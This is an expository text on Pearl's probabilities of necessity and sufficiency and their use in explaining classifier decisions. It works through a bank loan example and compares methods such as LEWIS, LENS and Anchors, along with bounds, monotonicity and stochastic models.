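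The gap grows quickly as the number of conditions increases. If a bank requires applicants to meet ten independent conditions, and 90% of applicants meet each one, every condition has a PN of 1 and a PS of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If only half of applicants meet each condition, PS falls to about 0.002. If the bank instead approves anyone who meets at least one of the ten conditions, and half of applicants meet each, PS is 1 and PN is about 0.002.

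The loan rule approves applicants who have both a high income and a clean record, or who have a guarantor. For any rule of the form "x and Q, or R", with the three independent, the PS of x is the probability of Q. So the PS of a high income is the proportion of applicants with a clean record, 0.90, and the PS of a clean record is the proportion with a high income, 0.50. The proportion with a guarantor doesn't affect either PS, but it does affect PN, because an approved applicant with a guarantor would have been approved without a high income or a clean record.

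Pearl proves that adding an independent condition that every approval must satisfy leaves PN unchanged, and that adding an independent alternative route to approval leaves PS unchanged. For example, our bank could add a final check that half of all applicants fail at random, or it could keep its original rule and also join a public scheme that gives loans to a random half of all applicants.

| Bank | Approved | Guarantor: PN, PS | Clean record: PN, PS | High income: PN, PS |
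|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 56% | 0.55, 1 | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.78, 0.90 |
| With the random check | 28% | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.78, 0.40 |
| With the public scheme | 78% | 0.28, 1 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.38, 0.90 |

The check doesn't affect PN because PN covers only approved applicants, all of whom passed it. The scheme doesn't affect PS because PS covers only refused applicants, none of whom the scheme selected. For all three features, PN is higher than PS with the check and lower with the scheme, although the bank treats guarantors, records and incomes as before.

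In real data, either probability can be much higher than the other. In the German credit data, Galhotra and colleagues found near-perfect sufficiency for account status and credit history but low necessity for the features in general, which is how an "or" rule behaves. They attribute the low necessity to several features counting in favour of an applicant, so that losing one seldom overturns an approval. For a classifier that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, they found that age had high necessity and low sufficiency, which is closer to an "and" rule. They point out that the data give household income for married people, and that getting older doesn't make anyone married.

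Both explanations are plausible, but the frequency of the outcomes could produce much the same pattern. About 70% of the people in the German data are good credit risks, while only about a quarter of those in the census data earn more than $50,000. If a classifier approves most people with or without a feature, that feature will have a low PN and, if it has any effect, a higher PS. The gap formula applies only loosely here, since the features influence one another and the scores are maxima over pairs of values. Still, when a feature is much more sufficient than necessary, it's worth checking how common the outcome is before drawing conclusions about how the classifier combines its inputs.

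### Which value is the cause, and which decision the effect

All of these results depend on which value of the feature we call x and which decision we call y. The PN of x for y is P(y'_{x'} | x, y). If we exchange x with x' and y with y', we get the PN of x' for y', which is P(y_x | x', y'). This is also the definition of the PS of x for y. Similarly, the PS of x' for y' equals the PN of x for y. The exchange doesn't change PNS.

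This is why "her low income was necessary for the refusal" and "a high income would suffice for approval" express the same counterfactual and have the same probability, 0.90. Hannart and colleagues switch between the two terms in the same way for weather, treating necessity for the "non-event" as sufficiency for the event.

The other results reverse as well. The bank refuses an applicant who has no guarantor and has either a default or a low income. Having a guarantor was an "or" condition for approval, but lacking one is an "and" condition for refusal, with a PN of 1 and a PS of 0.55. The approval rates with and without a high income add up to 1.12, but the corresponding refusal rates, 0.08 and 0.80, add up to 0.88, so PN is larger than PS for refusals.

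This works only if we exchange both labels. If we exchange only the decisions, we get the PN of a *high* income for refusal, which is the probability that a refused applicant with a high income would have got the loan on a low income. Under the loan rule, that probability is zero.

Galhotra and colleagues call sufficiency the "dual" of necessity, and they use sufficiency to explain refusals and necessity to explain approvals. In one of their examples, a bank refused Maeve a loan, and the purpose of her loan has a sufficiency score of 28%. This is the probability that the bank would have approved her if she had wanted the loan for furniture. In another, the bank approved Irrfan, and his credit history has a necessity score of 53%, the probability that the bank would have refused him if his history had been worse. Both scores give the probability that a different value would have reversed the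 bank's decision. They have different names only because y always stands for approval, which matters for any claim that researchers prefer one kind of explanation to the other.

Even with x and y fixed, the probability of sufficiency and the probability of necessity measure different things. Exchanging the labels swaps their names but does not make them equal.

Comparing scores from different classifiers therefore requires knowing which outcome counts as y. Galhotra and colleagues also analysed COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A high sufficiency score for prior crimes here means that more prior crimes would probably raise someone's risk score, and the researchers found higher sufficiency for Black defendants than for white ones. People who ask what would have spared them an unwelcome decision may need different scores. A defendant with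 a high risk score needs the necessity score to learn whether fewer prior crimes would have lowered it, while a refused borrower needs the sufficiency score to learn whether a better credit history would have got her the loan.

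## Computing the scores from data and from the model

If we can set a classifier's features directly, and the features don't affect one another, we can compute PN and PS by counting. To find the PN of a high income, we pick out the approved applications with a high income from a sample of loan applications. We change the income in each to low, keep the other features the same, and run the classifier again. PN is the share that it now refuses. For PS, we pick out the refused applications with a low income, change the income to high, and find the share that the classifier now approves.

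The only error in this method is sampling error. Out of 10,000 applications under the loan rule, about 4,600 have a high income and are approved, so the standard error of the estimated PN is about 0.006. Only about 800 have a default and are refused, so the standard error for the PS of a clean record is larger, about 0.018.

Some features are hard to set. A classifier that labels photographs of faces takes pixels as its input, and there is no field for baldness that we could change. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, used a model that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers. They trained a small network to adjust a face's numbers so that the face gained or lost a chosen attribute and otherwise changed as little as possible. They then ran a classifier that labels faces as attractive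 or unattractive on 200 generated faces and on the altered versions, to see when the label changed. Adding heavy makeup or youth was the most likely way to turn "unattractive" into "attractive", and adding baldness or a moustache was the most likely to do the reverse. (They report the second result as a high necessity score for increasing baldness. In the terms used here, it is *not* being bald that was necessary.)

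To check their method, Alipour and colleagues also used it to explain a simple model whose weights they knew. The attributes with negative weights had high necessity scores when increased, and those with positive weights had high sufficiency scores. This confirms the direction of the effects but not the size of the scores. The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent, but the researchers concede that their method doesn't separate them well. If the network also makes a face look older when it makes it balder, the score for baldness includes some of the effect of age.

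### When counting isn't enough

Real features often affect one another. Suppose that half of the low-income applicants with a recent default would have avoided it if their income had been high all along. Changing only the income field in the 40 refused low-income files still gives a PS of 36/40, or 0.90. But if the applicants had actually earned more, two of the four defaults in this group would not have happened, and PS would be 38/40, or 0.95. The first figure measures the effect of editing the income field, while the second measures the effect of actually having a higher income. We can't compute the second by rerunning the classifier alone, because it depends on how income affects defaults.

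In other cases, a regulator or journalist may have only a list of past applications and decisions, with no classifier to run. The list gives one income and one decision for each applicant, but not the decision she would have received with a different income.

Missing decisions can leave PN and PS anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, a lender could secretly toss a fair coin for each applicant, approving only online applicants on heads and only branch applicants on tails. Approval is then the *exclusive-or* of "online" and "tails", meaning that exactly one of the two is true. Half of the applicants in each channel get a loan, so even a randomized experiment would find that applying online has no average effect. Yet every decision would have been reversed if the applicant had used the other channel, so PN and PS are both 1.

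A second lender ignores the channel and approves everyone whose coin lands heads. Its records look exactly like the first lender's, but its PN and PS are both 0. (Pearl's coin bet has the same structure.) A third lender could use the exclusive-or for 30% of its applicants and ignore the channel for the rest, which would make both probabilities 0.3. So any amount of data on channels and decisions is compatible with any value from 0 to 1.

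### Bounds and exact formulas

Most data are more informative than this. Tian and Pearl worked out exactly how much we can learn about PN and PS under different assumptions.

It helps to sort applicants into four types. The bank would approve some with or without the feature and refuse others with or without it. It would approve a third type only with the feature, and these applicants are *helped* by it. It would approve the fourth type only without the feature, and these are *hindered*. PNS is the share of applicants who are helped. Under exogeneity, the approval rate among people with the feature is the share who are always approved plus the share who are helped. The rate among people without it is the share who are always approved plus the share who are hindered. Two rates can't determine three unknown shares, but they do limit them:

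max(0, P(y | x) − P(y | x')) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(y | x), P(y' | x')).

The lower bound holds because only helped applicants can make the first rate exceed the second. The upper bound holds because every helped applicant gets y with the feature and does not get it without the feature. Dividing both bounds by P(y | x) gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by P(y' | x') gives those on PS. Tian and Pearl proved that the bounds are *sharp*, which means that narrowing them requires further data or assumptions.

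| Feature | Approval rate with it | Approval rate without it | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| No recent default | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| High income | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.78 to 0.87 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Applying online (coin lender) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

For the guarantor, the two rates determine both probabilities, because the bank approves everyone who has a guarantor and so having one can't hinder anybody. When a feature raises the approval rate, the gap between the bounds on PNS equals the largest share of applicants the feature could hinder, which is the smaller of P(y' | x) and P(y | x'). The bounds are therefore narrow if nearly everyone with the feature is approved, or if hardly anyone without it is.

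Under monotonicity, the feature never prevents the outcome for anyone, so PN, PS and PNS all equal their lower bounds. The lower figures in the loan rule's three rows are therefore the true values.

If the feature isn't exogenous, the approval rates can be badly misleading. Suppose high earners find guarantors more easily. Out of 1,000 applicants, 200 have a guarantor, and 180 of these have a high income. Of the other 800, 320 have a high income. As before, 90% of every group have a clean record. The bank now approves 468 of the 500 applicants with high incomes and 20 of the 500 with low incomes. Treating income as exogenous gives a PN of (0.936 − 0.04)/0.936, or about 0.96. But 180 of the 468 have a guarantor and didn't need their income. The other 288 did, so the true PN is 288/468, or about 0.62.

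Tian and Pearl's formulas for this situation still assume monotonicity, but they replace exogeneity with knowledge of what would happen if everyone had the feature, or if nobody did:

- PN = [P(y) − P(y_{x'})] / P(x, y)
- PS = [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x', y')
- PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_{x'})

The bank approves 488 of the 1,000 applicants. If all 1,000 had low incomes, it would approve only the 200 with guarantors. The 288 lost approvals all come from the 468 people who have both a high income and a loan, because lowering incomes doesn't affect anyone whose income is already low. Dividing 288 by 468 gives the correct 0.62. Without monotonicity, the same information would put PN between 0.62 and 0.68.

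Without exogeneity, we need both records and an experiment to narrow down PN and PS. Either one alone leaves them anywhere between 0 and 1, even if we assume monotonicity. With both, we can also test monotonicity, because it implies that P(y_x) ≥ P(y) ≥ P(y_{x'}). Data that violate this inequality refute monotonicity, but data can satisfy it even when monotonicity is false. For the exclusive-or lender, for example, all three probabilities are 0.5, although applying online hinders half of its applicants.

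### LEWIS

Galhotra and colleagues built LEWIS, a system that applies these results to classifiers. They named it after the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causes and explanations in terms of counterfactuals. LEWIS takes a record of a classifier's inputs and decisions, as well as a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. It doesn't need the equations that describe those effects.

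LEWIS computes PN, PS and PNS within a subgroup k by also conditioning each on k. For example, the necessity score is P(y'_{x'} | x, y, k). An empty k gives a global explanation, a k that fixes a few attributes gives a contextual one, and a k that fixes all of them gives a local one. For decisions with more than two possible values, such as a credit score, LEWIS sets a threshold and tests whether the result would cross it.

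As well as scoring necessity for approvals and sufficiency for refusals, LEWIS reports how far each attribute counted for and against the applicant. For example, a refused applicant's savings count against her by the highest sufficiency score that any larger amount would have. They count in her favour by the sufficiency score of her actual amount compared with smaller ones. This second score is the share of refused applicants with smaller savings whom the bank would have approved if they had saved as much as she has, so it describes those applicants rather than her.

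To estimate the scores, LEWIS looks for a set of attributes C that, together with k, accounts for any association between the feature and the classifier's inputs that isn't due to the feature's own effects. Under monotonicity, the necessity score is then

[Σ_c P(y' | c, x', k) · P(c | x, k) − P(y' | x, k)] / P(y | x, k).

The sum is the refusal rate that people with the feature would face if they lost it. LEWIS estimates this by matching them on C with people who don't have it. In the example of the high earners, C is the guarantor. Of the 500 applicants with a high income, 36% have a guarantor and 64% don't. The bank approves every low-income applicant who has a guarantor and refuses every one who hasn't, so the high earners' refusal rate on a low income would be 0.64. Their actual refusal rate is 0.064. The difference, 0.576, divided by their approval rate of 0.936, is again 0.62, and this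 time no experiment was necessary. The formula for sufficiency works the same way in the other direction:

[Σ_c P(y | c, x, k) · P(c | x', k) − P(y | x', k)] / P(y' | x', k).

Here it gives 0.90. Without monotonicity, LEWIS can still compute bounds on the scores. If the user has no causal diagram, LEWIS assumes that nothing confounds the comparison and uses raw approval rates within the subgroup. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the scores then measure a correlation, which has a causal meaning only if the assumptions are true.

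#### Features that the classifier never sees

Because the diagram can include variables that aren't inputs, LEWIS can score a feature that affects decisions only through other features. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, set its prices by how close each customer lived to a competitor's store. The algorithm didn't use income, but poorer customers tended to live further from competitors and so paid more. We couldn't rerun such an algorithm with a different income, because income isn't an input, but LEWIS can still give income a positive score. Galhotra and colleagues therefore propose using LEWIS to check fairness, with scores of zero for race or sex as one criterion.

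LEWIS counts a proxy only if a path of arrows in the diagram leads from the feature to the decision. If low incomes and remote addresses both resulted from where people grew up, and income had no effect on address, income would score zero even though poorer customers would still pay more.

#### Recourse

LEWIS also uses the sufficiency score to recommend recourse, an action by which a refused applicant could obtain a better decision. The user lists the attributes that the applicant can change and the cost of each change, and LEWIS searches for the cheapest combination with a sufficiency score of at least some threshold α. Under monotonicity, the condition becomes

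P(y | new values, k) ≥ P(y | current values, k) + α · P(y' | current values, k),

so the action has to turn at least a fraction α of the refusals among similar applicants into approvals. LEWIS approximates the left side by a regression, which lets it solve the problem with integer programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of discrete choices.

If we know only that an applicant refused under the loan rule has a low income, a high income has a sufficiency of 0.90 for her and a guarantor has a sufficiency of 1. If getting a better-paid job would take her less effort than finding a guarantor, LEWIS would recommend the job at a threshold of 0.85 and the guarantor at 0.95. At the lower threshold, one in ten people who followed the advice would still be refused, namely those with a recent default.

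#### How well it works

In the German credit data, which cover 1,000 people and 20 attributes, LEWIS gave account status and credit history much higher scores for sufficiency than for necessity. Raising a current account from below zero to above 200 marks was more likely to reverse a refusal for older applicants than for younger ones. Galhotra and colleagues attribute this to older people's better credit histories. Nobody knows the true scores for real data, so the researchers could only judge whether the results seemed sensible and agreed with earlier studies.

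They therefore also built a synthetic version with 10,000 records and six attributes, writing the equations themselves so that they could calculate the true scores. LEWIS's estimates were close to the true scores on average and became more stable as the sample grew. Age and sex affected the synthetic credit score only through account status and savings. LEWIS detected their influence, whereas SHAP and a standard measure of feature importance scored both attributes near zero. For 1,000 refused cases and a threshold of 0.9, every action the recourse program recommended had a true sufficiency above 0.9 and the lowest possible cost.

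LEWIS had the correct diagram in these tests, so they show that the formulas and the program work when the assumptions hold. They give much less evidence of how well LEWIS would work on a lender's real data, for which somebody has to guess the diagram.

### A score of 28% for one applicant

Maeve, the refused applicant from the German data, had a sufficiency score of 28% for borrowing to buy furniture. This is odd because the classifier is deterministic. If we change the purpose of her loan to furniture and nothing else in her file, the classifier will return either a yes or a no.

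Galhotra and colleagues define the probability for a deterministic classifier as the sum of the probabilities of all the sets of inputs that could result from the change and that the classifier would approve, so all the uncertainty is about the inputs. If Maeve had wanted furniture, she might also have asked for a different amount or a longer repayment period, and 28% could be the chance that the classifier would have approved the whole altered application.

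The 28% could also come from how LEWIS estimates the score. With 1,000 people and 20 attributes, the data may include nobody who matches Maeve on everything except the purpose of the loan. LEWIS fills such gaps by fitting a regression to the classifier's decisions on other people, and a regression can easily return 0.28 where the true answer is 0 or 1. If the purpose of a loan affects none of the other attributes, the 28% can only come from the regression.

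Galhotra and colleagues don't say how much of the score is due to each. The difference matters for Maeve. In the first case, she faces real uncertainty about what else would change. In the second, the lender could quickly resolve the uncertainty by rerunning her file, so it has little reason to give her an estimate based on other people.

### Does monotonicity hold for real classifiers?

Monotonicity holds for some classifiers by design. If a scorecard adds points for each favourable feature and compares the total with a cut-off, an extra favourable feature can never turn an approval into a refusal. Monotonicity isn't guaranteed for more flexible models, and Galhotra and colleagues expect neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to violate it. They ran LEWIS on both using census data, but they had no true scores to compare against, so we can't tell from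 the results how much the violations distorted the scores.

Monotonicity is a particular concern for features without a natural order, such as the purpose of a loan. LEWIS orders two purposes, such as "furniture" and "car", by comparing the classifier's output for each. This may show which purpose does better overall, but monotonicity requires that switching to the better purpose never makes the decision worse for any applicant.

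The best evidence for LEWIS is an experiment in which Galhotra and colleagues changed the synthetic data so that age sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. They measured the violation of monotonicity as the share of people with x' and a favourable decision who would lose it if they had x instead. When this share was below 0.25, the estimates were within 5% of the true scores and ranked the attributes correctly.

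That reassurance may not hold for other data. Suppose a feature is exogenous, the approval rate is 0.6 with it and 0.5 without it, and one in five of those approved without it would be refused with it. The violation is 0.2, which is within the range that Galhotra and colleagues found harmless. The feature hinders 10% of applicants, so it must help 20% because the approval rates differ by ten points. The true PN is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, but the monotonic formula gives 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. The error is small if approvals without the feature are rare, and large if they are common and the feature has little average effect.

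Anyone who can run the classifier can test for violations of monotonicity by adding the feature to approved files that lack it and looking for refusals. But if the features don't affect one another, the same person could calculate PN and PS by counting, without assuming monotonicity. The assumption is therefore mostly needed where nobody can check it properly.

### Exact values without monotonicity

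Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, get exact values from a different assumption. A causal Bayesian network is a causal diagram with a table of probabilities for each variable, given the variables that directly affect it. Galhotra and Halpern assume that, once we fix all the other direct causes of a decision, the decision someone would get with the feature is independent of the one she would get without it. PN then depends only on ordinary conditional probabilities, which we can estimate from records:

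PN = Σ_c P(c | x, y) · P(y' | x', c),

where c runs over the combinations of the other direct causes. PS is the same with x and x' exchanged, and y and y' exchanged.

They consider the assumption reasonable if we observe all the direct causes of the decision, and unreasonable if a hidden factor affects the decision both with and without the feature. In the coin lenders example, if the records include the coin, we know that the exclusive-or lender's approved online applicants all had heads and that it refuses branch applicants with heads, so the formula gives the correct PN of 1. If the records omit the coin, the formula gives 0.5 for both lenders, although the true values are 1 for the exclusive-or lender and 0 for the other.

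For a deterministic classifier with complete records, the assumption is true because the inputs fully determine the decision. The formula then amounts to looking up the classifier's decisions for people who differed only in the feature. For a high income under the loan rule, this gives the same PN as before, 36/46, without assuming monotonicity. But it requires a lot of data. With 20 yes-or-no features, the other 19 can combine in 524,288 ways, and the records need examples of every combination that matters.

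Bounds are also hard to estimate for small subgroups. Wang and Li (2025), in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, follow an earlier recommendation that each subgroup have about 1,300 experimental and 1,300 observational records. They simulated a population with 15 observed yes-or-no attributes, which makes 32,768 subgroups. Even with 50 million records of each kind, only about 2,000 subgroups had enough. They trained several kinds of model on these subgroups to predict the bounds on PNS for the rest. The best, a small neural network, was off by about 0.02 on average, while a support vector machine missed the upper bound by about 0.15.

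In Wang and Li's simulation, the same equations govern every subgroup, so large subgroups are a good guide to small ones. A real classifier may treat a rare group quite differently, and a rare group is often the one an auditor cares about. Better prediction also doesn't narrow the bounds. If the true bounds on PNS for a subgroup are 0.1 and 0.6, a perfect model would predict 0.1 and 0.6.

### Decisions that are partly random

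All of Tian and Pearl's calculations assume that a decision is fixed once we know everything that affects it, including hidden factors such as the lender's coin. But some decisions may still be random even then. For example, a classifier might draw a new random number every time it runs, so that the same file could be approved on one run and rejected on the next.

Pearl's three steps for computing counterfactuals fail when a variable is random even given the background conditions. Galhotra and Halpern, crediting Beckers, give a simple example. Suppose a variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we observe a 1. Pearl's first step updates our beliefs about the background conditions, but the randomness isn't part of them. The last step therefore draws the variable again and gives a probability of one half that it is 1, even though we have already observed a 1.

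*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) uses a rule that avoids this. An outcome stays the same if all its causes do, and is redrawn at random if any of them changes. When there are no hidden factors, PN is P(y' | x'), PS is P(y | x), and PNS is their product. For a lender that approves half of its applicants at random through either channel, PN and PS are both 0.5. The same records can therefore yield a PN of 1, 0 or 0.5, depending on whether a hidden coin interacts with the channel, a hidden coin alone decides, or the decision is irreducibly random.

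PN is 0.5 even though the channel makes no difference to anyone's chances. It is positive only because a fresh draw might have come out differently. Watson and Beckers notice the same effect when they apply their theory to medicine, where even a useless treatment "harms" some patients in this sense. They suggest using that level of harm as a baseline. A necessity score for a random classifier needs a similar baseline, or people will mistake a feature with no influence for an important one.

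Watson and Beckers prove that, without further assumptions, random models give exactly the same bounds on PN, PS and PNS as deterministic ones. Ordinary monotonicity, however, is a very demanding assumption for a random decision, because it requires that, for every hidden state, y is either certain with the feature or impossible without it. Watson and Beckers replace it with *stochastic monotonicity*, which requires only that the feature never lowers the probability of y. The exact values obtained under ordinary monotonicity then become lower bounds, and the upper bounds are often below those that hold without assumptions. For a high income under the loan rule's approval rates, PN would lie between 0.78 and 0.84 instead of between 0.78 and 0.87.

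Two further assumptions each require the user to choose a number. The *margin condition* assumes that all probabilities are at least ε away from 0 and 1, whatever the hidden state. Watson and Beckers tried it on census data, using a model of how a university degree affects the chance of earning over $50,000, with age hidden. At the correct ε of about 0.12, the range for PN shrank from 0.34 to 0.07 and the range for PS from 0.19 to 0.03. *Soft exogeneity* limits how strongly hidden factors can affect who has the feature. In a model fitted to a trial of a job-search programme in Michigan, it cut the ranges for all three probabilities by about 40%.

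In both tests the researchers knew the correct number because they had fitted the model themselves. In practice a user would have to guess it, and a wrong guess can produce a narrow range that doesn't contain the true value. The data can rule out some guesses but can't identify the right one, so Watson and Beckers recommend reporting the range for several guesses. Most classifiers can't satisfy the margin condition because they are deterministic. Once all the inputs are fixed, they return y with probability 0 or 1, so the condition is false for any ε above zero, even if an outsider who sees only part of each file can't tell.

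## Sufficiency as precision, necessity as recall

Watson and colleagues avoid most of these estimation problems by defining necessity and sufficiency without counterfactuals. Their 2021 paper, which they extended in 2022, starts from a *factor* c, meaning any condition that a case either meets or doesn't, such as "has a high income" or "has a clean record and a high income". They also choose a distribution of cases, which they call the context. They then define:

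- the sufficiency of c for decision y as P(f = y | c), the share of cases meeting the condition that get the decision;
- the necessity of c for decision y as P(c | f = y), the share of cases with the decision that meet the condition.

Both quantities are familiar from testing classifiers. Suppose we tried to predict the bank's decisions by guessing "approved" for everyone with a high income. The first quantity would be the *precision* of our guesses, or how many of them were right. The second would be their *recall*, or how many of the approvals we caught. (Watson and colleagues abbreviate their measures to PS and PN, but here those letters always stand for Pearl's probabilities.)

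Under the loan rule, 50 of every 100 applicants have a high income. The bank approves 46 of those 50, so the precision is 0.92. It approves 56 applicants in all, so the recall is 46/56, or 0.82.

| Feature | Precision | Recall | PS | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor (A) | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.55 |
| No recent default (B) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| High income (C) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

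Precision and PS rank the features in the same order. Under exogeneity and monotonicity, the two are related by

precision = P(y | x') + P(y' | x') · PS,

which for a high income is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. A feature with no influence at all has a PS of 0, but its precision is the overall approval rate, here 0.56.

### Why a clean record now ranks first

Recall and PN disagree about which feature is most necessary. PN puts high income first, while recall puts a clean record first, because 54 of the 56 approved applicants have one. Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

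recall = P(c) · precision / P(y).

The first term is how common the feature is. A clean record has the lowest precision of the three features, but 90% of applicants have one, so most approved applicants have one too. If only one applicant in ten had a high income, the recall of high income would fall from 0.82 to 0.34, while its PN would stay at 0.78.

Recall can be high for a feature the bank ignores. Suppose 99% of applicants give a phone number and the bank never looks at it. Giving a phone number has a recall of 0.99, higher than any feature in the loan rule, and a PN of 0. Watson and colleagues were therefore wrong about common factors when they told a reviewer worried about senseless factors that unexplanatory ones should score low on both measures. Dividing recall by the frequency of the feature would remove the problem, but the result is precision divided by the approval rate, so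 it measures nothing separate from sufficiency.

The case for recall is that it measures how fully a factor covers the possible routes to a decision. A clean record does well, since only two of the 56 approved applicants lacked one. This helps describe the people who get loans, but unlike PN, recall doesn't measure how many of them needed their clean record to be approved.

### Converse and inverse

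In logic, "x is necessary for y" has two equivalent forms: "if y, then x" and "if not x, then not y". The first is the *converse* of "if x, then y", and the second is its *inverse*. The corresponding probabilities, P(x | y) and P(y' | x'), can differ. For a clean record, P(x | y) is 0.96 and P(y' | x') is 0.80, because the bank refuses 8 of the 10 applicants who have a default. For a guarantor, they are 0.36 and 0.55. The two probabilities are equal if the number of cases with both the feature and the decision equals the number with neither, or if nobody gets the decision without the feature.

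Watson and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the converse. The first is that it can express more. Logic has two forms of sufficiency and two of necessity, which makes four probabilities. Precision and recall, applied to a factor and then to its absence, produce all four. For example, the recall of *lacking* a high income for refusal is 40/44, or 0.91. If we start instead from P(y | x) and P(y' | x'), negating the feature and the decision just swaps the two, so we never get the others. This is true, but anyone who wants the other two probabilities can report them as well, and being able to express all four is not a reason to call any particular one "necessity".

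Their other reason is an example about education. Out of 100 invented loan applicants, half have a bachelor's degree, and the bank approves 5 of the 50 graduates and 10 of the 50 others. Only a third of the approved applicants have a degree, so the recall of having a degree is 1/3. The inverse is the refusal rate among people without a degree, which is 40/50, or 0.8. Watson and colleagues find 0.8 far too high for something that most successful applicants lack, and think it shows instead that lacking a degree is often sufficient for refusal.

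This is a good argument against using P(y' | x') to measure necessity, but P(y' | x') isn't Pearl's PN. PN is the fraction of the five approved graduates who would have been refused without their degrees, which the table doesn't show. Watson and colleagues say that their argument would be the same if the figures came from a randomized trial. In that case, Tian and Pearl's bounds would leave PN anywhere between 0 and 1. The graduates did worse than the others, so if we assume that a degree never helps anybody, PN is 0. Recall would then put the necessity of a degree at 1/3, even though having one could only hurt an applicant's chances.

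Recall in a trial also depends on how the experimenter divides the applicants. If 90% of them received degrees instead of half, and the bank approved each group at the same rate as before, 9 out of every 11 approved applicants would have degrees. The recall of a degree would then rise from 0.33 to 0.82.

#### Pearl's necessity as a kind of sufficiency

Watson and colleagues can still reproduce Pearl's probabilities by choosing the right context. They take people who had both the feature and the decision and remove the feature, and they take an equal number who had neither and add it. The factor c is a tag on the cases with the feature added. The share of tagged cases that get y is then PS, and the share of untagged cases that *don't* get y is PN. (The 2021 paper puts the tag on the wrong half, which the 2022 article corrects.)

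Both shares are precisions, so when sufficiency is defined as precision, Pearl's necessity is the sufficiency of the feature's absence for the other decision. Pearl has no counterpart to necessity defined as recall. The earlier result that exchanging the labels turns PN into PS shows the same relationship between necessity and sufficiency within Pearl's own definitions.

But Pearl may not be missing anything. P(c | f = y) is the necessity of the factor for the decision, but by the same definitions it is also the sufficiency of the decision for the factor. It measures how safely we can infer a clean record from an approval. That inference gives us a reason to think the record is clean, but it doesn't explain why the bank approved the loan.

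Recent work hasn't generally adopted the converse as its measure of necessity. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, cite Watson and colleagues but use the inverse. They look for a region of inputs inside which a model gives a certain output and outside which it doesn't, and they multiply the rate at which the output occurs inside the region by the rate at which it doesn't occur outside. For a high income under the loan rule, the product would be 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. Urbaniak and colleagues keep Pearl's counterfactual definitions for the bank that refused Alice.

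### LENS

Watson and colleagues built an algorithm called LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency) to find good factors. The user supplies the classifier, the context, a finite list of factors, an order of preference among them, and a threshold τ. The user might prefer factors with fewer features, for instance, or changes that cost less. LENS then works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of cases from the context and run the classifier on them.
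2. Go through the factors from most to least preferred, skipping any factor if LENS has already accepted one that the user prefers to it.
3. Estimate the precision of each remaining factor, and accept the factor if its precision is at least τ. If the sample is limited, use a statistical test to decide whether the true precision reaches τ.
4. Report the accepted factors with their precisions, and the share of cases with the decision that the factors cover between them. This share is their joint recall.

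Suppose we apply LENS to approvals under the loan rule, preferring fewer features and setting τ to 0.95. It accepts a guarantor alone, but rejects a clean record alone and a high income alone because their precision is too low. It then skips every combination that includes a guarantor and accepts a clean record together with a high income. Every approved applicant meets at least one of the two accepted conditions, so their joint recall is 1, and LENS has recovered the bank's rule.

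If we lower τ to 0.90, LENS accepts a high income by itself and never tests the combination. The clean record is then left out of the explanation, although it has the highest recall of any single feature. This can happen because LENS selects factors only by precision, which Watson and colleagues consider the main quantity of interest in most applications.

Joint recall helps in choosing the threshold τ. Raising τ usually leaves fewer factors, which cover fewer of the routes to the decision. If we consider only single features, for example, LENS accepts just the guarantor at τ = 0.95, for a joint recall of 0.36. At τ = 0.90 it also accepts a high income, and joint recall rises to 1.

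Watson and colleagues prove that, given exact precisions, LENS finds all and only the factors that reach the threshold and have no preferred rival that also reaches it. When LENS must estimate the precisions, no other method with the same false positive rate finds more of these factors.

#### The context in practice

In the LENS experiments, the context usually consists of hybrids rather than a sample of real cases. LENS makes these hybrids by copying some features of the case being explained into reference cases, or the other way round. The reference cases are often ones that received the opposite decision.

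This brings their sufficiency much closer to Pearl's. Copying an approved applicant's high income into the files of all refused applicants gives Pearl's probability of enablement, and copying it only into the files of refused applicants who had low incomes gives his PS. So with a suitable context the two definitions of sufficiency can agree, and the real disagreement is about necessity.

### Anchors and Shapley values

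Watson and colleagues argue that several popular explanation methods already measure sufficiency in their sense. Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018, explains a decision with a rule that holds for the input and nearly always leads to the same decision. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the rule must reach a precision of τ with probability at least 1 − δ, and Anchors looks for the rule that meets this condition with the greatest *coverage*, the share of inputs to which the rule applies. It estimates precision by keeping the features in the rule fixed and varying the rest.

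An anchor's precision is the sufficiency of its rule when the varied inputs are the context. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) likewise finds that its measure of local sufficiency equals an anchor's precision.

An early version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest rule with high precision, on the grounds that short rules are easier to understand and usually cover more cases. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default program for text still minimizes length, because measuring coverage takes a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts. The shortest rule may not have the highest coverage. Suppose an approved applicant has a guarantor, a clean record and a high income, and τ is 0.95. The shortest rule is "has a guarantor", which covers 20% of applicants. "Clean record and high income"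 is longer but covers 45%. LENS would report both rules.

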